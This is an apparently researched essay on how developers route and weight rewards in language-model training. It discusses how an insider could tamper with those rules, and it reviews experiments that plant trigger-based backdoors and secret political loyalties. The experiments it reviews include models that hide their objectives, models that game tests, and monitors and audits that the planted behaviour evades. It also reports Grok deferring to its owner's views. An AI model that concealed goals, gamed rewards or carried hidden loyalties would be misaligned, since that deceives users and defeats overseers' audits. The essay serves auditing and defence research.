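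Reflection added those two graders to fix a problem that began on another route. Some of its tasks required the model to ask a simulated customer for missing information. After training on them, the model also began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. Reflection kept the customer tasks and penalised the habit on the conversation route. Such spill-over means that a penalty on one route may exist only because of a reward on another, so an auditor who reads either rule alone could misjudge its purpose.

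For some instruction-following tasks, each prompt has its own reward criteria. Outside suppliers provided these tasks with an average of about 22 written criteria per prompt, and a response earned the reward only if it met every required criterion. Suppliers can therefore influence rewards without access to Reflection's code. Each criterion is recorded in the data, but there are far too many for a reviewer to read, and a slanted criterion on a handful of prompts would look like the rest.

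Even with a complete set of rules, an auditor needs the run number and the judge's version. Without them, the auditor could examine a genuine rule that never shaped the released model. *Beam Model Technical Report* analyses 318 post-training runs, some of them with changed reward functions. Reflection also collected new human ratings every two weeks and periodically recalibrated its judges, because raters' priorities shifted from completeness towards focus as the model improved.

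### Rewards that depend on how risky a request is

Researchers who train agents to use software tools safely often sort requests into more than two groups. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with a simpler rule, based on work from 2025, that uses four checks, each scored 0 or 1. C is 1 if the response is complete, I is 1 if the agent used any tool, T is 1 if every tool it used was on a safe list, and F is 1 if it refused.

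| Type of request | Reward | What earns a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | C · I | Finish and use a tool |
| Sensitive | C · I · T | Finish and use only safe tools |
| Harmful | C · F · (1 − I) | Refuse and use no tools |

The program multiplies the checks, so failing any one of them gives a reward of zero. The rule is easy to audit because anyone can work out every possible reward by hand. It is also crude, because on a benign request, an agent that calls an irrelevant tool and finishes earns as much as one that does the job well.

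Loye and colleagues' own method scores each response from −1 to 1 on tool use, tool inputs (called arguments), the safety of the final reply, and helpfulness. The reward is a weighted average, and the weights depend on the type of request:

| Type of request | Training prompts | Tool use | Arguments | Final reply | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2,000 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Sensitive | 235 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
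| Benign | 118 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

In an invented example, one agent refuses a request and scores 1 on each of the three safety measures and −1 on helpfulness. Another completes the task carelessly and scores 0 on the safety measures and 1 on helpfulness. With the weights for harmful requests, the refusal earns 1 and the careless attempt 0. With the weights for benign requests, the refusal earns −0.33 and the attempt 0.67. With the weights for sensitive requests, the refusal scores higher by only 0.41 to 0.29. The average weight on helpfulness across the whole dataset is 0.40, but no prompt has that weight.

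The helpfulness component of the reward has weight on only 15% of these prompts. When Loye and colleagues removed it, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model on a test of ordinary tool use still fell slightly, by 2.1 percentage points.

The weights also depend on a checklist that a language model, GPT-5.1, writes for each training prompt. GPT-5.1 selects which of the four measures apply, and if it leaves one out, the others count for more. On a benign request, helpfulness normally supplies two-thirds of the total weight, but it supplies three-quarters if the checklist leaves out the final reply. The trace is therefore a type label and a checklist for every prompt, plus the instructions that GPT-5.1 followed when writing the checklists.

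The researchers also tried letting the language model set the weights separately for each prompt. Across three models, safety was 0.1 to 3.0 points worse than with fixed weights, and performance on ordinary tasks changed by at most a point in either direction. They chose fixed weights, partly because these are simpler and easier to reproduce. The result is useful to auditors because, at least in this case, a short table of weights that a person can read worked as well as thousands of per-prompt weights, which nobody would read.

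### Learned selection of reward models

Developers can also let a learning algorithm pick the reward model. LASER, a research method from 2024, treats this choice as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler working out which of several slot machines pays best. The algorithm picks a reward model, the language model trains on its scores, and the algorithm uses the outcome to improve its next choice. It has to keep trying reward models that look worse, in case its early estimates were wrong.

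A selector is appealing because reward models have different strengths, and running all of them on every response takes a lot of compute. The selector can learn that one model ranks mathematical reasoning well and another is better on conversation, without anyone writing a table.

This makes auditing harder because the selector changes during training and may assign the same prompt to different reward models at different times. The configuration file can list the candidate models, but an auditor needs a log of which model scored each response to reconstruct the rule. An insider could also influence the selection indirectly by adding a reward model to the pool or changing the feedback used to train the selector.

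### How verl chooses a scorer

Published code shows the mechanism in more detail than most reports do. verl is an open-source library for reinforcement learning with language models, first released by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Its basic reward manager, the part of the program that assigns rewards, handles a batch of responses as follows:

1. It checks whether the batch already contains scores from a reward model. If so, it returns them and skips everything below.
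2. For each response, it reads the correct answer, the source label and a free-form field called `extra_info` from the record.
3. It passes these and the text of the response to a scoring function.
4. It takes the number that comes back as the reward. If the function returns several named values, it uses the one called `score` and stores the rest.
5. It prints a limited number of examples for each source label.

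The scoring function can apply any rule to the source label. It doesn't automatically receive the prompt, which the manager converts to text only for printing. A function that treats one subject differently must therefore use the label, the response, or `extra_info`, which can include a copy of the question. An auditor who searches the code for a politician's name may find nothing, because the name could be in the data.

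According to verl's *Implement Reward Function for Dataset*, developers write the source label into the data files before training. The reward manager reads the label from the `data_source` field by default, but a setting can point it to any other field in the record. An auditor should check that setting before assuming that `data_source` affects the reward.

Because of the shortcut for existing scores, a reviewer might carefully read a scoring function that never ran. The reviewer would then have to find out which program produced the scores and whether that program used its own routes.

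The printed examples give little protection. The manager prints the prompt, response, correct answer and score, but not the source label. In each batch, it prints the first examples from each source up to a set limit, or nothing if the limit is zero. Suppose that a batch has 512 prompts, 0.4% of all training prompts concern the senator, and the limit is one example per source. If the prompts about the senator have their own label, the manager prints one in about 87% of batches. If they share a label with all the other prompts and the order is random, it prints one in about 0.4% of batches.

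Stored scores are more useful, but only if the scoring function returns its components separately. If it adds helpfulness and even-handedness together and returns one number, an auditor can't recover the weights from that number. Returning the components by name takes almost no extra work and lets an auditor check them later.

The scoring function is often a chain of conditions on the label. *upload_model / __init__.py*, a file that a private user posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, appears to be a modified copy of verl's version. It sends six mathematics datasets to one scorer, four programming datasets to another, and geometry problems to a third. A further condition covers any label that starts with "aime", the name of an American mathematics competition. This condition can also cover a new dataset without any change to the code, so an auditor needs a list of the labels that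 were in the data as well as those in the code.

A label that matches no condition causes an error in this file, and also in VeRL-Omni's *Source code for verl_omni.utils.reward_score*, part of a related library for models that produce images and sound. This is a good safeguard against accidents because a misspelt label stops the run, whereas a default scorer would have given those prompts the wrong kind of reward without warning. It does not protect against someone changing one valid label to another.

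Training libraries can reward the same dataset differently. In verl's example for GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, a correct answer receives 1 and a wrong answer in the right format receives 0.1. XTuner, another open-source training library, gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one by default. Both schemes are reasonable, and their values are easy to change.

verl has since adopted a newer default for calculating rewards, which Ding describes in *Reward Loop* (2026). It spreads the work over many machines and sets an order of priority. If the configuration names a custom scoring function, verl uses that. Otherwise it uses a reward model if someone has enabled one, and falls back on the built-in rules if not. Naming a custom function therefore overrides an enabled reward model, whose setting stays in the file and could mislead a reader. The configuration records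 where the custom function is, but an auditor needs a copy of the function as it was during the run, since someone could later edit the file without changing its name.

Custom functions can also call a judge, and the judge's instructions may be ordinary text inside the same file. In one of Ding's examples, the function gives a response 0 if it can't find a number in the judge's reply. This is harmless if it happens at random, but if a judge declines to rate anything about a certain politician, every response on that subject gets 0 from that component. The effect is the same as setting the component's weight to zero for that subject, even though nobody chose a weight.

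Some scorers run on another computer. Another of Ding's examples sends the response to an OpenAI service, and VeRL-Omni's *Reward Interface* lists functions that call external scorers for images and sound. The training code shows only the request. The scoring rule is on the other machine, and its operator may update it without telling anyone.

The code shows that routing by source label is a standard feature of public tools. Companies with private systems probably have something similar, but none of this shows what a particular company does.

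### What the published accounts leave out

An auditor would want a full table of routes, with the scorer, weights and share of prompts for each. Loye and colleagues come close to providing one, but for a research project with 2,353 training prompts. Reflection gives a complete breakdown of the examples that the alignment teacher imitated before reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, it gives shares for the safety tasks and factual questions, and describes the other components without a comparable table.

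Developers say even less about how often prompts are misrouted. Meta measured the errors of its 0.15 threshold but described the tagged prompts only as ones that might lead to unsafe responses. Loye and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's checklists with versions that people had corrected, and found the corrected versions generally stricter. That comparison doesn't test the harmful, sensitive and benign labels, which affect the reward more.

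These errors matter most for small routes. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of questions about the senator and wrongly flags 1% of other prompts. If 0.4% of prompts concern the senator, the route receives about 1.4% of all prompts, and only 28% of those are about the senator. The model also trains on the other 72%, perhaps questions about other politicians, with the wrong weights. An auditor who knew only the route's stated purpose would underestimate its size by a factor of more than three.

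Developers also rarely publish the instructions they give their judges. Reflection explains what its safety judge sees and how a judgement becomes a pass or fail, but its account of the safety training omits the judge's full instructions and error rate. Developers have a fair reason to withhold some of this information, because people who know exactly how a judge works can write responses that fool it. That reason doesn't apply to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

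Public documents are therefore good evidence that conditional rewards are common, but they reveal little about whether any particular set has been misused. ModelScope's *post training*, a guide to another reward manager, describes automatic statistics on the distribution of rewards. Developers who split such statistics by source label and kept them could answer many of an auditor's questions without publishing anything.

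### The case for keeping conditional rewards

Scoring every prompt in the same way would remove the risk of tampered routes but make the model worse. Refusing is the right response to a request for help with a bomb but a failure on an algebra problem, so any scorer that handles both has to treat them differently.

The developer could use a single judge with one set of instructions and let it decide what each prompt needs. That would remove the routes from the code, but the reward would still depend on how the judge interprets each prompt. An auditor can read a table that assigns harmful requests to a safety scorer. To learn which requests a judge treats as harmful, the auditor has to test it on many prompts, and the results may change when the developer updates the judge. A ban on explicit routes could therefore make rewards harder to inspect.

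The published experiments don't measure exactly how much a ban on conditional rewards would worsen results. Loye and colleagues tested one fairly uniform reward, in which a separate safety model gave every completed response either 1 or −1. On an 8-billion-parameter model, this reward cut the average risk score from 52.7% to 26.0%. A crude rule that distinguished three types of request reached 24.2%, and their detailed method reached 15.9%. The crude rule did only slightly better than the uniform reward, so much of the detailed method's improvement probably came from its finer scoring. On another model, both the uniform reward and the crude rule ruined the agent's ability to use tools. These results support detailed rewards more clearly than conditional ones.

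The stronger argument for conditional rewards is that in some cases the correct reward clearly depends on the task, as with Beam's treatment of "I don't know". A uniform reward would produce a model that either guesses at facts or avoids answering ordinary questions.

A narrower restriction might be practical. Developers rarely have a legitimate reason to use different weights for one named politician, so they could forbid routes that single out a person or organisation unless someone outside the training team approves them. Questions about the model's own identity would need an exception, and so might temporary safeguards before an election. The rule would cover the most obvious kind of special treatment, but not a route for "tax policy" that happened to help one candidate.

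## Experiments that plant narrow behaviour and try to detect it

A ban on routes that single out a politician is worth having only if such a route can change a model. The arithmetic shows which answers training would favour, but not whether the model would learn to slant its answers about one senator without changing its other answers. Researchers have studied this by deliberately planting narrow behaviour in models, and some then tried to detect it with methods an outside auditor might use.

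### A reward that changes sign with the opening line

Rando and Tramèr described an early version of the problem in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2024). In their attack, a person rating responses for training sabotages the ratings so that the model helps with dangerous requests only when the prompt contains a trigger. An insider who can edit the reward code can set the score directly, without having to work through the ratings.

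Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, gave themselves the insider's kind of control. They used group-relative training on gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose parameters anyone can download. A judge scored how fully each response delivered what the user had asked for, and the reward was

R(x, y) = w(c(x)) · h(x, y)

Here h is the judge's score, from 0 to 1, and w depends on the prompt's category. The value of w was −1 for a harmful request without a trigger and +1 for every other prompt, including a harmful request with a trigger.

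In one run, the trigger was an opening paragraph in which the user claimed to be one of the model's graders. A full answer to a harmful request earned a reward of 1 with that paragraph and −1 without it. A refusal earned about 0.1 or −0.1, so training favoured answering when the paragraph was present and refusing when it was absent.

The researchers tested the model on 313 harmful requests not seen in training. At the start of training, it gave no seriously harmful answers, with or without the opener. After 150 training steps, it gave them to 96% of requests with the opener and under 1% without it. A safety test that never used the opener would have found almost no seriously harmful answers.

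Khursheed and colleagues call this a somewhat unrealistic threat because the attacker needs control over the training reward, but the insider considered here has that control. The more serious limitation is that this was a single run with a very common trigger. Half of all prompts had the opener, and a quarter were harmful requests with it, compared with 0.4% of prompts for the senator route.

The absolute numbers are much closer. The run included 2,400 harmful prompts with the opener, compared with 2,048 for the senator route in the earlier example. Nobody diluted the prompts in this experiment, so it can't show whether the number of prompts or their share matters more.

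### Whether normal rewards elsewhere hold the model back

Khursheed and colleagues also tested whether normal rewards on other prompts can restrain a narrow behaviour through the model's shared parameters. They first trained copies of gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution of five rules, which included being honest and avoiding serious harm. They then rewarded the copies for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, and penalised them for answering when the same requests were in plain words.

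The original model's rate of harmful answers to the rewritten requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps, while the copies with a constitution reached 60%. By 120 steps the difference had almost disappeared, with the copies at 85–91% and the original at 92%.

The researchers also tried rewarding obedience to the constitution on all the other prompts, which made up three-quarters of each batch. This slowed the narrow behaviour considerably but did not prevent it. Six runs reached 16–32% after 60 steps and 57–73% after 120.

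In the senator example, about twelve prompts reward even-handedness for every one that doesn't, compared with three to one in the experiment. The higher ratio might suppress the slant for longer, or perhaps for the whole run, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would.

A copy trained without the constitution's rule against harm resisted about as well as those trained with it, at 59% after 60 steps compared with 55–64%. The delay therefore came from something other than the rule that the new reward was breaking. Similarly, a developer's rule about political fairness might not specifically protect fairness against a contrary reward.

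Another variant used the simplest form of conditional weighting, changing the scorer by prompt category. A constitution judge scored every plain prompt, and the helpfulness judge scored every prompt rewritten as mathematics. After 60 steps, copies trained on two of the three constitutions gave harmful answers 45–65% of the time, not far below their rates when the helpfulness judge scored every prompt. Copies trained on the third stayed at 25–31%. Khursheed and colleagues did not see that advantage in their other tests, and each constitution had only one round of character training behind it, so the difference may be due to chance. Using a strict judge for one category of prompts is therefore not a reliable safeguard for another category.

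A separate experiment on reward hacking, where a model cheats to pass a test instead of doing the task, gives even less reason to rely on spill-over. The researchers trained models in coding environments that rewarded cheating. In some runs, about a quarter of the generated text came from conversations that rewarded following the constitution, including its rule against gaming a measure of success. These models cheated on held-out coding tasks just as much as those trained without the conversations, apparently because they had learned to follow the rule in conversation but cheat when coding.

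### What the model has to do already

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model writes during training. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded several models for producing a particular film quotation. A model that produced it 3.5% of the time at the start did so 99.9% of the time by the end. One that started at 0.5% reached only 10%, and those that started at zero stayed at zero.

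These models got credit only for the exact words. With partial credit for near misses, the model that began at 0.5% rose to nearly 50%. Partial credit also helped another model on a mathematics competition problem. Its success rate rose from 4% to 10% when only the right answer counted, and to 92% when correct steps also earned credit.

Judges usually give partial credit, which probably explains how gpt-oss-20b learned to answer after the opener even though it gave no seriously harmful answers at the start. A slightly more forthcoming reply could score a little higher than a flat refusal. A political slant would depend less on partial credit, because most models presumably write a somewhat one-sided answer now and then, and a judge that scores liveliness on a scale would score it higher.

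Clay and colleagues also found that a bad reward can do most of its damage on tasks similar to the prompts that received it. They trained OLMo 3, another open model, on 100 mathematics problems with random rewards. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 86% to about 32%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from about 65% to 62%, and on an instruction-following test from about 79% to 77%. Training with random rewards on 10,000 prompts of mixed kinds ruined all three scores.

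The training set contained only mathematics problems, not a broad mix in which they were a small part. This makes the result more striking in one way, because there were no other prompts to preserve the model's other abilities. However, the experiment does not show how few bad prompts would be enough among many good ones.

### How far planted behaviour spreads

Narrow training sometimes has broad effects, which helps auditors because general tests could pick them up. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misaligned on unrelated ones, which they called "emergent misalignment". *School of Reward Hacks*, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), reports a similar effect in models that had learned to game harmless tasks.

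The conditional rewards in *It's Just a Small Weapon* caused much less spread of misalignment. Each model answered eight open-ended questions 25 times, and after every kind of training at most 0.5% of the answers showed serious misalignment. Yudelson and colleagues (2026), who built the coding environments used in the reward-hacking experiment, titled their own account *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment in an RL-only setting*. Whether misalignment spreads seems to depend on how the training works, and reinforcement learning on a narrow behaviour doesn't guarantee that it will.

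In simulated office tasks, where the model can do things such as leak confidential documents, every model did take harmful actions more often after the training that rewarded harmful answers. The rate was 6–11 percentage points lower in control runs that replaced the rewarded harmful prompts with benign ones. An auditor who ran this test might learn that something was wrong with the model, but not that mathematical notation was the cause. Training a model to favour a senator is also much milder than training it to help with crime, and may not increase harmful actions in these tasks.

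The behaviour's spread to closely related prompts looks more useful for detection, because an auditor could find the behaviour without guessing the exact wording. The model trained on the grader's opener also gave harmful answers after similar openers, including a paraphrase that shared none of the trigger words. Openers that negated the original had less effect.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger trained Qwen-2.5 models to favour one politician, whom they call A, when users expressed extreme views that would help him if acted on. The three main models rarely favoured anyone else this way. A less selective variant with 7 billion parameters did so in 19 of 100 conversations about other politicians, although the automated judge probably overcounted and the true figure may be nearer 13. This variant favoured the politician most like A in 9 of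 17 conversations and the one least like A in none of 11. The samples are small, but they suggest that an auditor who suspects a model of favouring a particular person should also test whether it favours that person's allies.

Narrow behaviour may be easier to detect partway through training than in the finished model. Midway through training, the model in the opener experiment gave harmful answers to up to a third of requests without the opener, before it learned to tell the two cases apart. Lamerton and Roger saw the same pattern when they trained a model to produce a fixed sentence in response to a fixed phrase. It wrongly produced the sentence on 21% of other prompts after about 1,000 training examples, and on 1% after 16,000. If this holds for reward weights, auditors could more easily find a narrow change by testing copies of the model saved partway through a run, but developers would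 have to keep those copies and auditors would have to ask for them.

### Asking a model about its hidden objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known quirks of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four human teams with different levels of access then investigated the model in an auditing game. Direct questioning never revealed the objective under realistic conditions, but analysis of the model's internal activity could recover it.

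In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The resulting model catered to supposed preferences of reward models, for instance by ending an answer on photosynthesis with film recommendations. It also catered to preferences that the researchers had left out of the reinforcing stage, so it had learned something more general than a list of habits.

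Before a final stage of training in concealment, an automated questioner could get the model to explain what it was doing. Afterwards, the model almost never confessed, even when the questioner already knew the secret. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried two indirect methods, having the model write the user's side of the conversation and having it complete a third-person text about the assistant. These yielded almost no relevant information, whereas Marks and colleagues had obtained it from 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively.

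All of these figures measure how often the model admitted to the behaviour. The model went on adding film recommendations and needless decimal places at the same rate as before, so an auditor who compared many ordinary answers could have noticed the pattern without a confession. To detect a slant about a senator, an auditor could ask ordinary questions about the senator and comparable politicians, and score the answers.

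Confessions are probably even less reliable when someone has changed a reward weight. The models in the auditing game had read documents about the quirks they exploited, so they had information to reveal. A model trained with altered weights never sees those weights, and might describe itself as balanced without hiding anything. Models also make false confessions. When Lamerton and Roger checked the 106 responses their automated judge had flagged as revealing a loyalty, only 71 did.

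Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into thousands of separate features. One feature became active on the words where the model showed a quirk, such as recommending a film or encouraging people to vote. The autoencoder was trained on the ordinary Llama model, so an auditor may not need to build a new one for each suspect model. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and the same feature also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects. They did not run an auditing game, and say they are unsure whether the feature would have led a team to the answer.

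Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so auditors can check the reasoning as well as the answer. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, 92% of the harmful answers from models with a constitution followed reasoning that explained why the rules did not apply. For the model without a constitution, the figure was 34%, and it often gave no justification at all. A monitor that flags this kind of reasoning could catch some kinds of tampering during training. But a lively, one-sided answer about a senator breaks no obvious rule, so the reasoning before it might contain nothing to flag.

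### Searching for a loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger's experiment is closer to the political case. They used example conversations to train three main models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to encourage politician A's extreme supporters to act on their views. All three models did so in about 70% of held-out test conversations of this kind. They did so in at most 2.5% of conversations where the condition was missing, and in at most 1% of those with a different politician.

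On ordinary conversations, the trained models' word probabilities barely differed from those of the originals (KL divergence below 0.006). An auditor relying on average drift would have missed the planted behaviour, just as average reward weights can hide an unusual weight in one category.

The researchers then audited the models using five fixed methods, such as asking directly about a loyalty, starting the model's reply for it, or letting it write both sides of a conversation. They repeated the audits at five levels of auditor knowledge. Each figure in the table is the share of 150 responses that revealed the loyalty, after a person checked the positives.

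| What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Also the condition that sets it off | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Also the politician, but not the condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Knowing the name helped a little, mostly through direct questions, which worked on 10–17% of attempts, but knowing only the condition did not help. A result of 0 out of 150 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

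The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic that holds whole conversations with a model and scores them. They ran 20 conversations for each model and level. At the first four levels, the trained models scored much like untrained ones. They differed only when Petri was given both the politician and the condition. People who read those transcripts found the loyal behaviour in 40–50% of conversations with the three trained models, but they also found loyal-looking behaviour in 70% of conversations with the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was apparently willing to help almost anyone. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Petri's own scores did not consistently separate the trained version from the original.

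Comparing A with other politicians gave a clearer answer. With full knowledge, the fixed methods revealed a loyalty to A in 18% of 50 responses from the 7-billion-parameter model. When the researchers replaced A's name with four others, the rates were 4–8%. A single model's behaviour towards one person is therefore hard to interpret on its own, so auditors need matched cases for comparison.

The auditors may have failed partly because the models had learned the behaviour so narrowly. The models activated less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the test set. Three further versions, trained with the planted examples diluted among ordinary ones, activated in 56–65% of test conversations but in only 3 of 60 Petri conversations with full information. Black-box methods can't detect a behaviour that doesn't occur during the audit. A loyalty that activated more reliably in real use would be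 more dangerous, but it might also be easier to detect.

An auditor who knows neither the principal nor the condition may need a very large number of conversations to find them. If there are 25 plausible principals and 20 plausible conditions, and each pair needs 20 conversations, the search takes 10,000 conversations. With 2,000 principals, it takes 800,000. A slant produced by a topic-based reward rule needs a smaller search because the topic is the condition. With 25 principals and no separate conditions to try, the search takes 500 conversations. The harder part is detecting a small effect, since a reader can recognise incitement to violence in one transcript but may need dozens of answers to establish a mild political slant.

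### Reading the training data

Checking the training data worked better than questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, 100 random conversations from each training mix and asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each was as training data. They told it nothing about the politician or the loyalty.

| Share of planted examples | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, planted |
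|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The last row is based on a single conversation. At that share, a random sample of 100 conversations would contain about three planted ones on average, and none about 4% of the time. At the senator route's 0.4%, a sample of 100 would usually contain none. A company could avoid this sampling problem by having the monitor read every conversation, but people would then have many more false alarms to check.

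However, finding one planted conversation can be enough to reveal a problem. An earlier write-up of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* argues that the planted conversation from the most diluted mix had no innocent explanation, because it showed an assistant giving practical guidance for political violence. A person who came across it would open an investigation.

Dilution did little to weaken the loyalty, which activated at similar rates in all three versions even though the share of planted examples varied fourfold. The researchers had kept the number of times the planted examples appeared in training roughly constant and added more ordinary conversations. That number therefore seems to matter more than the examples' share of the data, at least when a model learns by imitating text. A route that receives a tiny fraction of prompts could therefore still matter, although the effect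 could be different in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own responses.

### From planted data to changed weights

Data monitoring succeeded because the planted text was shocking. A changed reward weight adds no text. It changes how often training reinforces a lively, one-sided answer that the model could have written before the change. A monitor that reads only conversations doesn't detect this and would probably rate each conversation 1 or 2.

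| | Lamerton and Roger | Khursheed and colleagues, opener run | Senator example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Example conversations | Sign of the helpfulness score | Weights on two components |
| Share of training | About 3% to 65% | 25% | 0.4% |
| Behaviour that results | Encouraging extreme political acts | Answering dangerous requests | One-sided answers, if the model learns them |
| Could a reader of the data notice? | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

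Of these experiments, the opener run is the closest to tampering with reward weights, because the researchers varied the reward by prompt category and let the model write its own responses. Even in that run, a reader of the training logs would have found detailed answers to dangerous requests. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might craft training data that gets past a monitor.

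The results on auditing the finished model carry over better, since those methods don't depend on how the model acquired the behaviour. An auditor without a name to test would probably struggle in either case.

None of these researchers shifted weight from one reward component to another for a small prompt category or data source and then had auditors look for the result. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same prompts with several reward components, and to lower the weight on even-handedness for one subject when training only one of them. Comparing the copies on that subject, on related subjects and on general tests would show how large the slant becomes and how far it spreads. Auditors who didn't know the subject could then try to identify it, first by questioning the models and then with the reward logs as well.

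## Political and company bias observed in deployed models

Researchers and journalists have found politically slanted answers in released models, and a few signs that models favour their own developers. No public evidence ties any of these cases to tampering with a reward rule. Outsiders usually can't see the reward settings, and they have no copy of the model trained with the normal reward weights for comparison. The same slant could come from the text a model first learned from, the human ratings behind its reward models, or something the developer adds after training, such as a web search, a filter on the answers, or a system prompt (instructions the model receives before every conversation).

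### An unauthorised change to Grok's prompt

For several hours in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, told users of the social network X about claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, though many of them had asked about something else. *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (404 Media, 2025) reports that one of these users, a baseball podcast, had asked for a player's statistics.

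xAI explained that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company admitted that its code review for prompt changes "was circumvented". It reversed the change and promised more checks on employees' edits. It did not say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI has since published Grok's system prompts, and The Decoder (2025) notes that the company had also blamed an unauthorised modification for an incident that February.

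xAI could identify the cause in this case because it could see what had changed in the prompt and when. Outsiders must rely on the company's account, but the timing supports it. A prompt change takes effect at once and can be reversed just as quickly, whereas retraining a large model usually takes much longer than a few hours.

In this documented case, someone bypassed a company's review to change a model's political answers, but did not tamper with the reward. A changed reward would probably be harder to notice and slower to undo, because the resulting behavior is stored in the model's parameters. Publishing the system prompt wouldn't reveal a changed reward.

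### Grok 4's searches for Musk's views

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and within days users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and Palestine, 54 of the 64 citations in the answer referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). The news site TechCrunch saw the same behaviour on several other controversial topics. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes reproducing it on his first attempt. He asked which side Grok supported and demanded a one-word answer, and the model searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict.

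The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI's official instructions for Grok 4 did not include following Musk. xAI's explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), was that when users asked questions such as "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions. According to xAI, it then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company that had built it. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported that xAI had changed the system prompt by 15 July. In a comment in the prompt, a developer promised that "a fix to the underlying model" was coming.

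The search queries and visible reasoning show how Grok 4 reached these answers, but not why it tried to agree with its owner. The promised fix suggests that at least part of the cause lay in training and that the new prompt only masked it. The model might have learned this behaviour from articles that link Grok with Musk, from training on its identity as an xAI product, or from a reward that happened to favour such answers, but no public record shows which.

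This appears to be the deployed case that *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites as evidence that the problem is current. It shows that a released model can defer to one powerful person without the developer announcing it. It is weaker evidence of a deliberate loyalty, because xAI disowned the behaviour and users could see the model's searches. A model that had absorbed Musk's views in training would not have needed to search for them, so users would have had much less evidence to find.

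### How developers measure even-handedness

Anthropic and OpenAI both published tests of political bias in late 2025. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test that uses pairs of prompts to ask a model for the same kind of help from two opposing political sides, such as an essay supporting each party's healthcare policy. The test has 1,350 pairs across 150 topics and nine types of task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades each pair of responses. A model gets a low score for even-handedness if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

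| Model | System prompt in the test | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | No | 97% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Yes | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | Yes | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Yes | 94% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | No | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | Yes | 66% |

Anthropic warns that system prompts can noticeably change the results, so the table doesn't isolate the effects of training. Grok 4's high score is also weak evidence about the July episode, because Anthropic published the test four months after xAI changed the prompt.

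Anthropic had a conflict of interest in grading its rivals with its own model, so it repeated part of the grading with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. The two models disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one response sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked, so Llama 4's low score depends partly on how the grader treats such responses.

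OpenAI's test has about 500 questions on 100 topics. In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company explains that it wrote five versions of the question for each topic, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, graded the responses for five faults:

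- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully
- refusing without good reason

The overall score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than the company's earlier models. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' neutrality more than charged conservative ones did.

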